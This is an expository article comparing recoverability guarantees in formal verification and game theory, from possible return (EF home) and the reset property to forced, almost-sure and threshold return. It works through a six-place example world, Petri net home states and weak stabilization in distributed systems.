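# Possible Return and Guaranteed Return: What a Recoverability Guarantee Needs When the Environment Is Uncertain

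## Agents, environments and the meaning of a way home

Recoverability is the ability of a system to return to a designated home state after leaving it. The home state may be a robot's charging dock, a communication protocol's reset state or a program's last checkpoint. Much of the theory comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems using mathematical models of them, and from the related fields of planning and game theory. People in these fields mean different things when they claim that a system can always get back, and much of the difference concerns what must bring about the return. The agent may be able to return by its own choices, or it may need luck or help from its surroundings.

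A case from hardware verification shows how much two of these answers can differ. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman discuss a protocol that keeps the memory caches of the Gigamax, a multiprocessor computer, consistent. The protocol had to be free of deadlocks, which are states from which some processor can never again access a memory cell. Engineers had expressed this as a formula requiring that, in every reachable state, some course of events lets the processor read the cell and some course lets it write to the cell. Alur and colleagues observed that the formula is true whenever all the processors could cooperate to give that one access, which they called "collaborative possibility". They thought the informal requirement called for "adversarial possibility", where the processor can get access no matter what the other processors do.

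### Six places

The same question arises in a much smaller environment. An agent's home is H, where it can stay or leave for one of four other places: a ladder L, a jammed door B, a guarded gate G or a cliff C. The agent has only one available action at each of these four places.

| Place | Action | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| H, home | stay, or go to L, B, G or C | the agent stays, or arrives where it chose to go |
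| L, ladder | climb | H, always |
| B, jammed door | push | H with probability 0.1, otherwise B again |
| G, guarded gate | ask to pass | H or G again, as the guard decides |
| C, cliff | jump | H with probability 0.7, otherwise X |
| X, dead end | wait | X, for ever |

The usual mathematical model of such a world is a transition system. In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) define this as a set of states, a set of actions and a relation of triples (s, α, s′), each meaning that state s′ may follow when action α occurs in state s, together with initial states and labels for the facts that hold in each state. "Home" is one such label. The system can be drawn as a graph with a node for every state and an arrow for every triple.

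The outcomes of an action in a state are the states that may follow it. Climbing at L has one outcome, and pushing at B has two. Environmental nondeterminism occurs when an action has several outcomes and the agent does not choose among them. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what happens next, including rusty hinges and guards.

A path is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by some action and some outcome. By a common convention, paths are infinite, which is why X has an arrow back to itself. One path from H goes to the door, fails once, gets through and stays at home forever (H, B, B, H, H, and so on). Another goes to the door and never gets through (H, B, B, B, and so on). Both are paths of the system in the same sense, and much of the dispute over guarantees is about how to treat the second.

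The agent's contribution is a policy, or strategy: a rule that tells it which action to take. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, describes the general form as a function from histories to actions, a history being the sequence of states and actions up to the moment of decision. A memoryless policy depends on the present state alone. "At H, always go to the ladder" is memoryless, whereas "visit the ladder once, then stay at home" requires the agent to remember whether it has been there. (A policy may also pick its actions at random.)

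When the policy is fixed, only the environment's choices remain open, and the resulting system is called the closed loop. If an agent starts at home and follows the policy "at H, always go to the door", its closed loop has only two states, H and B. The cliff still exists in the environment, but the agent cannot reach it under this policy.

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent whose actions have random outcomes. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define it by a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a function that assigns to each available action in each state a probability distribution over the next state. The example without the gate is an MDP. Once the agent has fixed its policy, only the random outcomes are left undetermined, so the closed loop is a Markov chain, in which the agent has a definite probability of getting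 home.

### Reading EF home and AG EF home

Computation tree logic (CTL), which Clarke and Emerson introduced in 1981, provides the notation for claims about what may or must happen along paths. Its formulas pair a path quantifier with a temporal operator. The quantifier E means "there is a path from here on which", and A means "on every path from here". The operator F means "now or sometime in the future", and G means "always from now on" (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023, *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*). G also stands for the gate here, and it is the operator only when it comes straight after a quantifier.

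EF home means that there is a path from the current state on which the agent is at home, now or at some later time. This is possible return. It is true at H, where the agent is already home, and at L, B, G and C, but false at X. Its truth does not depend on how likely return is, so it would still be true at C if the jump succeeded once in a million tries instead of seven times in ten. A path fixes both the agent's actions and their outcomes, so a path on which the guard opens the gate is enough to make the formula true at G, whatever his reason for opening it.

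AG EF home, the reset property, means that from every state reachable from the current one, there is a path on which the agent gets home. In the six-place world it is false at H, because the agent can walk to the cliff, jump and land at X. It is also false at L, because although climbing never fails, an agent that has climbed home can then set out for the cliff. The quantifier A covers the agent's own bad decisions as well as the environment's choices. Removing C and X from the world makes AG EF home true everywhere. Keeping them but fixing the policy of always going to the door makes it true in the closed loop that starts at H. A claim of this form is therefore incomplete until it is clear whether it covers everything the agent could do or only what a particular policy will have it do.

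Home can be a set of states rather than a single state. *QCTL model-checking with QBF solvers* (2020) defines the reset property for a set of at most m states: from every reachable state, the system must be able to reach at least one state in the set. The paper applies this property to a structure in which a root leads into n separate cycles. A system that enters a cycle never leaves it, so each cycle needs its own home state, and the property holds exactly when m is at least n.

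The reset property is unusual among specifications because it concerns paths that the system need never take. Linear temporal logic (LTL), the other common specification language, considers one path at a time, and a system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its paths does. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) glosses AG EF reset as "there is always a way to reach the 'reset' state" and gives it as an important property that LTL cannot express. The jammed door shows why. In a world that contains only H and B, with a working door and a start at B, AG EF home is true. It is false in a sealed world that contains only B and a door that never opens. The sealed world's only path, which stays at B for ever, is also a path of the working world. Any LTL formula true on all paths of the working world is therefore true in the sealed world too, so no LTL formula can be true in exactly the worlds that have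 the reset property.

The path that stays at B forever also shows the difference between EF home and AF home, which is true at a state if every path from that state eventually reaches home. AF home is true at L and false at B.

Neither E nor A singles out the agent. Alur and colleagues proposed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for this purpose. Its quantifier specifies a group of parties, so ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home means that the agent has a strategy that enforces a visit to home however everyone else acts. For a larger group, each member needs a strategy, and home must occur on every path compatible with those strategies. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) obtains CTL from ATL by allowing only one agent, so that E is the quantifier for that agent and A is the quantifier for the empty group. When there are several parties,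 E corresponds to the group that contains all of them. EF home therefore means that all the parties, including the door and the guard, can together bring about the return.

### Chance, other parties and ignorance

A plain transition system can represent an uncertain outcome only as several arrows leaving the same state. Baier and Katoen stress that the model supports no statement about how likely each arrow is. In their running example, a vending machine that has received a coin is in a state with two arrows, one towards soda and one towards beer. They first describe the choice as one the machine makes, and a little later as one the user makes by selecting a drink, but the drawing is the same in both cases. Several arrows may even represent design options, of which the designers will later keep only one.

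A way home depends a good deal on what determines which arrow is followed. Often it is chance with fixed probabilities. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force but reaches different speeds, because of many small effects that nobody can measure well enough. They call this aleatoric uncertainty and treat it as irreducible for practical purposes. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses the example of the video game Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is random even for someone who knows the game completely. The door at B and the cliff at C involve the same kind of uncertainty. An agent that knows the probability is 0.1 knows all there is to know about its next push, but still cannot tell whether the door will open.

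The guard at G, by contrast, may let everyone through, let nobody through, or decide after watching the agent, so no fixed number describes his behaviour. The standard treatment is a game in which the guard, like the agent, has a strategy, and the agent's policy wins only if it succeeds against every strategy the guard could adopt. A friendly guard has the same options as a spiteful one, so a guarantee that covers all of them holds whether or not he is hostile. Randour uses a two-player game when the environment is an antagonist, an MDP when it is purely random, and a stochastic game when both are present. The six-place world with its gate is a stochastic game. Badings and colleagues give a small example of a stochastic game in which one player permanently blocks the other's route to the target by choosing the same action every time in a single state, as the guard does if he always refuses.

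Another kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of how the world works. In another example from Badings and colleagues, a car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. The mass affects how the car accelerates, but it is not random, and without further information there is no basis for assigning probabilities to the values in that range. Weighing the car more accurately narrows the range. In the Tetris example, epistemic uncertainty would mean that the designer does not know in advance which arcade game the agent will have to play.

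An agent may also not know which arrows exist. If it has never tried the door at B, it might not know whether the door is jammed and opens one time in ten, or is bolted and never opens. If the door is bolted, there is no arrow from B to H, and even EF home is false at B. Badings and colleagues describe a model for this situation called the multiple-environment MDP, a finite set of MDPs that have the same states and actions but may have different graphs. The agent does not know which of these MDPs it is in.

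In practice the three sources mix. For example, the agent may know that the door is random but not know the probability. One cautious way to handle this is to use an uncertain or robust MDP, which replaces each probability distribution with a set of possible ones, and to find the policy that does best in the worst case. Badings and colleagues point out that such a model is a kind of stochastic game, where the agent chooses the action and an adversary then chooses the distribution. This adversary represents the agent's ignorance, and it resembles a real opponent only in part. If the probability at the door is fixed, the agent can learn a lot about it from a hundred pushes, whereas a guard who has opened the gate a hundred times can still refuse.

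### The door and the gate

B and G have the same graph. At each, the agent has one action, and one arrow leads to H while another leads back to the same state. EF home is therefore true at both, and AF home is false. More generally, any CTL formula about being at home has the same truth value at B and G, because its truth depends only on the arrows and on which states are labelled "home".

The agent's prospects at the two places nevertheless differ. At the door, the probability that n pushes all fail is 0.9 to the power n, which is about 0.35 after ten pushes and less than 0.01 after 44. It tends to zero as n grows, so an agent that keeps pushing gets home with probability one. At the gate, a guard who always refuses keeps the agent out for ever, and the model assigns no probability to the guard's choices. Whether return is guaranteed therefore depends on who or what settles each choice,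 as well as on the graph.

*The Complexity of Games with Randomised Control* (Bahmani, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper demonstration on another small graph, where the arrows stay fixed and only control of the nodes varies. A token starts at a node v0, from which it can move to v1 or v2, and from each of those it can move to a target or back to v0. A player called Max wants the token to reach the target, another called Min wants to prevent it, and whoever owns a node decides the move there. Max can force a win in four of the eight ways to divide the three nodes, those where Max owns at least two. So if coin tosses assign all the nodes before the game begins, Max wins with probability 1/2. If each node is instead assigned once, when the token first reaches it, the probability rises to 5/8, because both players can take earlier tosses into account when they move. If a new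 toss assigns the node at every visit, Max wins with probability 1. Even then Max does not win surely, meaning for every possible sequence of tosses, because Min could win every toss at v1 and v2, although the probability of this is zero.

### The candidate guarantees

A guarantee of recoverability can take any of the following forms. A computer can check each one on a finite model that the agent fully observes, though the algorithms and the amount of computation they need differ.

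- Possible return (EF home): from the present state, at least one sequence of actions and outcomes leads home.
- The reset property (AG EF home): possible return holds in every state that the system can reach.
- Forced return: the agent has a policy under which it gets home whatever the outcomes of its actions turn out to be.
- Almost-sure return: the agent has a policy under which it gets home with probability one.
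- Threshold return: the agent has a policy under which it gets home with at least a stated probability, such as the 0.7 of the jump at C.

When another party is involved, almost-sure and threshold return must hold whatever that party does. Then forced return implies almost-sure return, which implies threshold return at every level, and threshold return at any level above zero implies possible return. The reverse implications do not hold. In the door example, return is almost sure but not forced. In the cliff example, the highest probability of return is 0.7. In the gate example, return is possible, but the agent cannot guarantee any positive probability of it.

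The reset property falls outside this ordering because it concerns every reachable state, not just the present one. Any of the other guarantees can also be required at every reachable state. For example, one can require that the agent be able to force its return from every state it might reach. The ATL formula that Alur and colleagues preferred for the Gigamax has this form, with access to a memory cell in place of home.

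## The case for possible return

Possible return is the least demanding guarantee about the present state, and engineers mostly use it in the form of the reset property, AG EF home. In *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long include AG EF Restart in a short list of formulas that typically come up in verifying concurrent programs. The property is attractive partly because a computer can check it with a simple procedure that requires very little information about the environment.

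### Searching backwards from home

The procedure finds every state in which EF home is true by following the arrows backwards:

1. Start with the set of home states.
2. Add every state in which some action has some outcome already in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In the six-place world, the search starts with H. The first pass adds L, B, G and C, because each has an arrow to H. It does not add X, whose only arrow leads back to X. The second pass adds nothing, so the search ends with every state but X. If the world also had a corridor leading only to the ladder, the second pass would add the corridor. The shortest path home from a state added on pass n has n steps.

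The search finds exactly the states that can reach home. A state that enters the set on pass k has an arrow to a state that entered on the previous pass, so following these arrows leads home in k steps. Conversely, if the shortest path home from a state has k steps, the next state on that path enters on pass k − 1 and the state itself enters on pass k. The search stops in a finite system because every pass except the last adds at least one state.

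Clarke and colleagues describe the result as the least fixed point of the equation Z = home ∨ EX Z, where EX Z is true in any state that has at least one next state in Z. They specify the least fixed point because the set of all six places also satisfies the equation, since X has an arrow to itself and therefore a next state in the set. The search finds the smallest solution, which leaves X out, because it starts with a small set and adds only the states that the equation requires.

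The search doesn't use probabilities or a model of an opponent. The designer has to list what the guard can do, but not what he wants. This is useful early in a design, when people often know what can happen but not how often.

If the backward search leaves out a state, that state cannot satisfy any stronger guarantee either, because every stronger guarantee implies possible return. X is a dead end under any assumption about the environment, so even a friendly guard cannot help there. The backward search is therefore a sensible first test, whichever guarantee a designer ultimately wants.

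This assumes that the model contains an arrow for everything that can really happen. If a rescuer could fetch the agent from X and the designer forgot to include him, the verdict on X is wrong. Extra arrows can make a positive verdict wrong, because the path home may use an arrow that doesn't exist in reality, but a negative verdict still holds, because if there is no path home even with the extra arrows, there is none without them. Hillel Wayne, a consultant in formal methods, notes a related problem in Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026). Refinement, which replaces an abstract specification with a more detailed one, does not preserve possibility properties, because the detailed version may lack the path that made the abstract one pass.

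Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives a verification algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the formula and in the size of the transition graph. But the graph can be enormous. A circuit with n memory bits can have 2ⁿ states, and the number of states in a parallel system can also grow exponentially with the number of components.

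### The reset property on the example

A second backward search determines where AG EF home is true. The property is true in a state exactly when the agent cannot reach a dead end from there, so this search starts from the states that the first search left out, which here is only X. The first pass adds C, because the jump may end at X. The second adds H, from which the agent can walk to C, and the third adds L, B and G, which all have arrows to H. The agent can therefore end up at X from any of the six places, so AG EF home is false in all of them.

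At H the trouble is the agent's own freedom to walk to C, and a designer can remove it by restricting the agent. The policy of always going to the door is one cure, but any policy that never goes to C will do, since an agent that starts at H can then visit only H, L, B and G, and each of these has a path home. (A controller that restricts a system in this way while keeping a goal reachable is what control theorists call a nonblocking supervisor.)

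In a world with more actions, the designer would have to repeat the search on the closed loop, because a policy can also rule out a path that exists in the environment. If the agent could sit down at the foot of the ladder instead of climbing, EF home would still be true at L in the open system, but it would be false in the closed loop under a policy that always sits there.

### Home states in Petri nets

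Petri net researchers have their own terms for the reset property. A Petri net models parallel processes with tokens, which lie in places, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The state of the net is its marking, the number of tokens in each place. A home state is a marking that the net can reach from every marking reachable from the initial one. If the initial marking is a home state, the net is called reversible.

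Reversibility is often more than an application needs. *Reversible Computation in Petri Nets* (2021) points out that many systems need only to get back to some home state, which can differ from their initial state. For example, a production line might fill its buffers once and then keep returning to the same idle condition. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) confirms that a net can have a home state without being reversible.

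*Semiflows, Home Spaces, and Home States* (2025) shows that a net's initial marking is a home state exactly when every reachable marking is one. A reversible net can get from any reachable marking x to any other, y, by returning to the initial marking and going on from there to y. It can therefore undo anything it does, provided that the right transitions occur. The six-place world without C and X is also reversible, so the ladder, the door and the gate are home states there, as H is.

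Home can also be a set of markings, called a home space. According to *Home Spaces and Invariants to Analyze Parameterized Petri Nets* (2024), any larger set that contains a home space is also a home space, but the markings common to two home spaces may not form one. Suppose a system starts in a, then alternates between b and c forever. It can always reach a state in {a, b} and a state in {a, c}, but once it leaves a it can never return there. A designer can therefore have two recovery guarantees that both hold, even though the system cannot always reach a state that satisfies both.

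A Petri net has infinitely many states when tokens can accumulate without limit, and the backward search may then never stop. *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022) proves that an algorithm can still decide whether return is always possible when the sets of starting and home markings are semilinear, meaning that a finite list of vectors describes them. For a linear set of home markings, the method computes a set of bad markings, which has the same role as X in the six-place world. The net can reach a marking in this set exactly when return is not always possible. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

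Sometimes a proof can replace the search. Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998) gives a method for proving that a condition is always possible, which linear temporal logic cannot express as a formula. His example has two integers, x and y, both initially 0. Each step raises or lowers x by 1 or, if x is 0, may instead raise or lower y by 1. To prove that y = 17 is always possible, he uses a narrower rule that moves x towards 0 and then, once x is 0, moves y towards 17. Since the system can switch to this rule from any reachable state, a path to y = 17 always exists.

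The narrower rule is effectively a policy. An agent that chooses the steps can follow the rule and be sure of arriving, but if the environment determines them, the proof shows only that the environment could take the system there.

### Worlds where every action has one outcome

This difference disappears in a deterministic world, where each action in each state has exactly one outcome. If EF home is true at s, then some sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ leads from s to home, and a policy that takes these actions in order is certain to return. Conversely, if a policy forces return from s, following it gives a path from s to home.

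In a deterministic world, the reset property therefore guarantees that the agent can force its return from every reachable state. This helps to explain the property's popularity among hardware engineers. The next state of a digital circuit normally depends only on its present state and its inputs, so someone who controls the inputs can follow any path to the reset state. The argument fails when other components supply some of the inputs, as the other processors did in the Gigamax.

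Boppana, Rajan and colleagues (1999), in *Model Checking Based on Sequential ATPG*, use a machine with four states and one binary input:

| Present state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | D |
| B | A | B |
| C | D | A |
| D | D | C |

The input sequence 01010 takes this machine to D from any of its four states. Engineers call this a synchronizing sequence, and an operator can use it without knowing what state the machine is in. Boppana and colleagues write the property as AG EF D, but that formula is weaker, because it allows a different sequence for each state. In a two-state machine where input 0 swaps the states and input 1 does nothing, either state is always reachable, but no single sequence leads to the same state from both.

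A state that is always reachable makes other reset properties easier to check. If the machine can always get to D, and can get from D to some condition p, then it can always get to p. In the table, input 1 leads from D to C, so AG EF C is also true. Boppana and colleagues used this shortcut to turn AG EF questions into simpler EF questions, which they gave to a program for generating manufacturing tests. They tried 60 properties on four benchmark circuits, with a limit of 20 seconds for each. The test generator settled 33, while VIS, a conventional model checker, settled all 15 for one circuit and none of the 45 for the other three. The time a check takes may grow only linearly with the size of the graph, but the graph can still be too large to build.

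### Luck and help along the path

Outside deterministic worlds, the main objection to possible return is that the path home may depend on luck or help at every step. The backward search treats the cliff and the gate like the ladder, as if the agent chose the outcome. If the way home led over ten such cliffs in a row, EF home would still be true at the first, although the agent's probability of getting home would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. EF home would also be true at the start of a route through ten gates, although the agent would need the consent of ten guards.

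Possible return also becomes easier to satisfy as the environment becomes less predictable, because additional outcomes can only add paths. If there were any chance that a helicopter would pick the agent up at X and take it home, EF home would be true in all six places, and so would AG EF home. A designer who models the environment more cautiously, by including more unusual events, can therefore get a more reassuring result.

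Defenders of possible return have a good answer to the original cliff example, which is to require the reset property. This rules out any closed loop that includes C, because a failed jump leaves the agent with no path home. In a system that has the property, the agent still has a path home after an unlucky step, so an agent at the jammed door can always push again.

The gate is a harder case for defenders of possible return. If the agent's policy is always to go to the gate, the closed loop contains only H and G, and AG EF home is true, even though a guard who always refuses would keep the agent out forever.

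Lamport accepts that we may learn nothing about a system from a possibility property, but he argues that it can be a "sanity check" on the system's mathematical model. In his note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he gives the example of a cash machine. Nobody needs to specify that customers can press its buttons. But if customers could never press them in the model, the model would be wrong, and any other results about it would be suspect.

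Wayne uses possibility in much the same way. He considers possibility properties generally less useful in specifications than proofs that something bad cannot happen or that something good will. But a proof that every worker in a "Retry" state eventually leaves it is worthless if no worker can enter that state, so he also checks that "Retry" is reachable. The tools he mainly uses, Alloy and TLA+, do not support such checks directly. He instead uses them to test the claim that the state never occurs, and a counterexample shows that it can. This method does not extend to the reset property.

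On this view, AG EF home is worth checking because a failure exposes either a mistake in the model or a trap in the design. That is a sound reason to run the check, but passing it does not guarantee that the agent will get home.

### Weak stabilization

Distributed computing provides a stronger defence, because possible return can be achievable there when guaranteed return is not. A fault, such as a burst of memory errors, can leave the processes in a network in any combination of states, called a configuration. Designers want the network to recover from every configuration. They designate some configurations as legitimate, and these serve as home.

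A system is self-stabilizing if every execution, from any configuration, reaches a legitimate one. *The Theory of Weak Stabilization* (Gouda, 2001) proposes requiring only that, from every configuration, some execution reaches a legitimate one. Both definitions also require closure, meaning that once the system is in a legitimate configuration, it never leaves the legitimate set. Weak stabilization therefore combines closure with possible return from every configuration, including those that normal operation would never reach.

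Closure removes the difficulty with combining home spaces. If a system is weakly stabilizing to two conditions P and Q, and some state satisfies both, then it is weakly stabilizing to their conjunction. From any state, the system can reach P, and from there it can reach Q. Because P is closed, the system still satisfies P when it reaches Q.

Leader election, the task of singling out one process in a network, shows how much the weaker demand can gain. In *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007) study it for tree-shaped networks of anonymous processes, which run the same deterministic program and differ only in how many neighbours they have. A scheduler decides which processes act at each step. It must be strongly fair, which means that a process that is infinitely often able to act must eventually get its turn.

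No algorithm for this problem is self-stabilizing. In a chain of four processes, the two at the ends may begin in the same state as each other, and so may the two in the middle. If the scheduler activates every process that can act at every step, the end processes face identical situations and make identical changes, as do the middle two. This symmetry never breaks, so no process ever stands out as leader. Strong fairness permits this schedule, and a single execution that never converges rules out self-stabilization.

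Weak stabilization is possible with a simple algorithm. A known method finds the centre of a tree, which is either one process or two neighbours. A single central process becomes the leader. If there are two, as in the chain of four, each keeps a bit. If the bits differ, the process whose bit is true leads. If the bits are equal, both processes may flip theirs, and the network has a leader as soon as one flips alone, but never gets one if they always flip together.

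The algorithm therefore needs the scheduler's help, just as the agent at G needs the guard's. Devismes and colleagues describe the scheduler as an adversary in self-stabilization and a friend in weak stabilization. Allowing more schedules makes weak stabilization easier to achieve and self-stabilization harder. If the scheduler must activate every eligible process at each step, a deterministic program has only one execution from each configuration, so the two properties coincide. Weakly stabilizing leader election on the chain is then impossible too.

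This help is more plausible than the guard's because a real scheduler's choices seldom depend on the result. The scheduler only has to activate one of the two processes without the other at some point, and if it picks processes at random, a finite weakly stabilizing system converges with probability one. Designers also have less to prove. One standard technique assigns each state a rank that cannot decrease forever. Self-stabilization requires every step from a state outside the legitimate set to lower the rank or enter the set, while weak stabilization requires only one such step from each of these states. In a finite system, the backward search provides such a ranking, since each state's rank can be the number of the pass that added it.

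Gouda's own main argument is that building a system with real components introduces delays, and a small delay can destroy self-stabilization. In his example, two binary variables, u and v, can each copy the other when they differ, and a third records their common value when they agree. Without delays, u and v agree after at most one step. This can fail if the rest of the system reads v through a delayed copy, d. Suppose u and v start at 0 and d starts at 1. First u copies the outdated 1 from d, then d catches up with v and becomes 0, and then v copies the 1 from u. Now u and v are 1 and d is 0, so every value is the opposite of what it was at the start, and the cycle can repeat for ever.

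Gouda proves that a weakly stabilizing system remains weakly stabilizing under such a delay, provided that in legitimate states no other action can run whenever the action that updates v can. This is because a favourable execution can update the delayed copy before each step that uses it. In the example, updating d once at the start would make all three values equal, and the execution could leave the cycle this way each time it repeats.

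## The case for return the agent can force

A weakly stabilizing network recovers only if its scheduler makes helpful choices at some point. Many researchers who study open systems, which interact with an environment they do not control, don't accept guarantees that depend on such help. They require forced return, where the agent's policy must work whatever the environment does. Logicians express this requirement in ATL, and planning researchers call the search for such a policy strong planning. Game theorists study it as a reachability game, in which one player tries to reach a target and another tries to prevent this.

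### Players, moves and strategies

ATL formulas are true or false at the states of a concurrent game structure. Alur and colleagues define one by these parts:

- players, numbered 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states, with a list of the propositions, such as "home", that are true in each;
- for each player a and state q, a number dₐ(q) ≥ 1 of moves that the player can make there;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(q, j₁, …, jₖ) when the players choose moves j₁ to jₖ at q.

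The players choose simultaneously, and each combination of moves leads to exactly one next state. The only uncertainty is therefore about what the players will do, and the other players' moves determine whatever the agent's moves leave open.

The six-place world becomes a structure with two players, the agent and the environment. At H the agent has five moves and the environment has one. At L each player has one. At B, G and C the agent has one move and the environment has two, one for each outcome. Alur and colleagues call a structure like this turn-based, because at most one player has more than one move in each state. The model can't represent the door's probability of 0.1, so the environment acts as an opponent that chooses the door's outcome as freely as the guard's.

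The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F home is true at a state q if the members of a group A have strategies that ensure every possible path from q visits home, whatever everyone outside the group does. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home is true at L because the agent can climb, and the only possible path then goes to H at once. It is false at B because the agent can only push, and the path B, B, B, … remains possible.

*Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) gives an equivalent definition as a debate between two people. Eloise claims that the formula is true and Abelard denies it. In each round, she chooses the group's moves, and then he chooses everyone else's, knowing hers. She doesn't have to reveal her whole strategy in advance, but she loses if the debate goes on forever without visiting home. The guarantee covers the worst case because Abelard moves second, so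 the environment can always respond to the agent's move in the most damaging way.

### EF home as joint ability

EF home means the same as ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩F home, where "everyone" includes the environment, because together the players can produce any path by choosing the right moves. AF home corresponds to the empty group, for which no strategy is fixed and every path remains possible. Forced return lies between the two because only the agent's strategy is fixed.

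Supporters of forced return accept that EF home correctly describes this joint ability, but they object that people read the formula as a statement about the agent alone.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with a train outside a railway gate. The train can request entry, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The two can cooperate to get the train through, so the EF formula is true. Neither can guarantee this alone, because the controller can deny every request and the train may never make one. With only these two players, EF and ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F mean the same thing. If a signalman could also close the line, the second formula would require the train and controller to succeed whatever he did, while EF would require only that success be possible with his cooperation.

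### Searching backwards against an opponent

The backward search for forced return works like the search for EF home, except that it adds a state only if all the outcomes of some action are already in the set, where the earlier search needed only one. Game theorists call the final set the attractor of home. In the six-place world, the search starts with H, and the first pass adds L because climbing leads only to H. It doesn't add B, because a push may leave the agent at B, which is not in the set. G fails for the same reason, and C fails because the jump may end at X. The second pass adds nothing, so the agent can force its return only from H and L.

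The agent needs only one reliable action. If it could also walk from B to L, the second pass would add B, and the agent could get home in two steps without using the door. The second pass would also add B if, instead, a push always moved the agent, sometimes to H and sometimes to L, because both states would be in the set after the first pass. The agent would not know where it would land, but it could get home from either state.

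The proof that the search works covers the states it adds and the states it leaves out. A state added on pass k has an action whose possible outcomes all entered the set earlier. If the agent always takes such an action, each step moves it to a state that was added on an earlier pass, so it gets home within k steps. In a state that the search leaves out, every action has at least one possible outcome outside the set. If such an outcome occurs every time, the agent never enters the set and so never reaches home.

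This proof also supplies a memoryless policy and a deadline. Goranko and colleagues study a version of their debate in which Eloise must announce at the outset how many rounds she needs. In a finite structure this requirement changes nothing, since she can announce the number of the pass. In an infinite structure it can make a difference. For example, the environment might first put the agent down at any distance from home, after which the agent could walk home one step at a time. The agent could always get back, but it could not name a deadline before knowing the distance.

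The search again computes a least fixed point, as it did for EF home, but the equation is now Z = home ∨ ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X Z, where ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X Z means that the agent can force the next state to be in Z. The larger set {H, L, B, G} also satisfies this equation, although an agent at B might never get home.

Alur and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. For forced return, the algorithm can count, for each action, the outcomes not yet in the set, and add a state when one of its counts reaches zero, so it processes each transition only once. CTL has the same linear bound, but EF home only requires a path in an ordinary graph. Forced return involves an AND–OR graph, where the agent needs one good transition at its own nodes and every transition must be good at the environment's nodes. This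 can make forced return much harder to check when engineers describe a system compactly with Boolean variables instead of listing its states. A single backward step for EF is then a satisfiability problem, which is in NP, while Alur and colleagues note that a single step for ATL may need polynomial space or even nondeterministic exponential time.

Planning researchers make the same demand of plans. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Strong Planning in Non-Deterministic Domains via Model Checking*, give a procedure that finds plans guaranteed to reach a goal regardless of nondeterminism, and they implemented it in a planner called MBP. Their procedure is complete, so if it finds no plan, there is none. The plans can contain conditionals, which an agent needs when its next action depends on what the last one did, as with the push that may end at H or L. L has a strong plan for reaching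 home and B has none. (Strong cyclic planning, a weaker standard, accepts plans that keep trying, such as pushing the door until it opens.)

### Having the power to return and keeping it

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home concerns a single return from the present state. A designer usually wants something that lasts, and it is easy to confuse three ways of writing this:

- AG⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home: in every state that any combination of choices can reach, the agent can force its return.
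- ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home: the agent has a strategy under which it never loses the power to force its return.
- ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩GF home: the agent has a strategy under which it visits home again and again for ever.

The first formula is false everywhere in the six-place world. It is false even at H and L because, as with AG EF home, the A covers the agent's own bad decisions, such as walking to the door. If a designer removed the agent's options of going to B, G and C, the formula would be true at H and L.

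The second formula is true at H and L without any change to the world. An agent at H can stay there, or go back and forth to the ladder, and it can force its return at every point on the way. The formula is false at the other four places, where the agent can't force its return. The second formula is therefore better for an agent whose designer trusts it to avoid the door, while the first suits an agent that might go anywhere.

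The second and third formulas differ on a graph with three states. At s, the agent can wait and stay there, or go home to h. The only arrow from h leads to a trap t, which the agent can never leave.

| Formula | True in the six-place world at | True in the three-state graph at |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home | H, L | s, h |
| AG⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home | nowhere | nowhere |
| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F home | H, L | s |
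| ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩GF home | H, L | nowhere |

An agent that waits at s for ever can always force its return, so the second formula is true there. The third is false because the agent can visit home only once, and going there ends its ability to return.

This odd result comes from the way ATL treats nested quantifiers. In the semantics of Alur and colleagues, the strategy that satisfies an inner quantifier can differ from the one that satisfies the outer quantifier. In the second formula, the strategy of waiting satisfies the outer ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩, and the strategy of going home satisfies the inner one. No single strategy does both, and the formula doesn't require one. The third formula has only one strategic quantifier, so one strategy must produce all the visits. It belongs to ATL\*, a richer logic that allows two temporal operators behind a single strategic quantifier.

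The first formula implies the third, because the agent can force a visit to home, take one more step, and force another visit from wherever it lands. The third implies the second, because the agent can then force a visit from every state it passes through. The second and third are equivalent when the agent can choose to stay at home. The distinction therefore doesn't matter for a robot that can remain on its charging dock, but it does for a system that only passes through its home state, such as a checkpoint followed by a risky operation.

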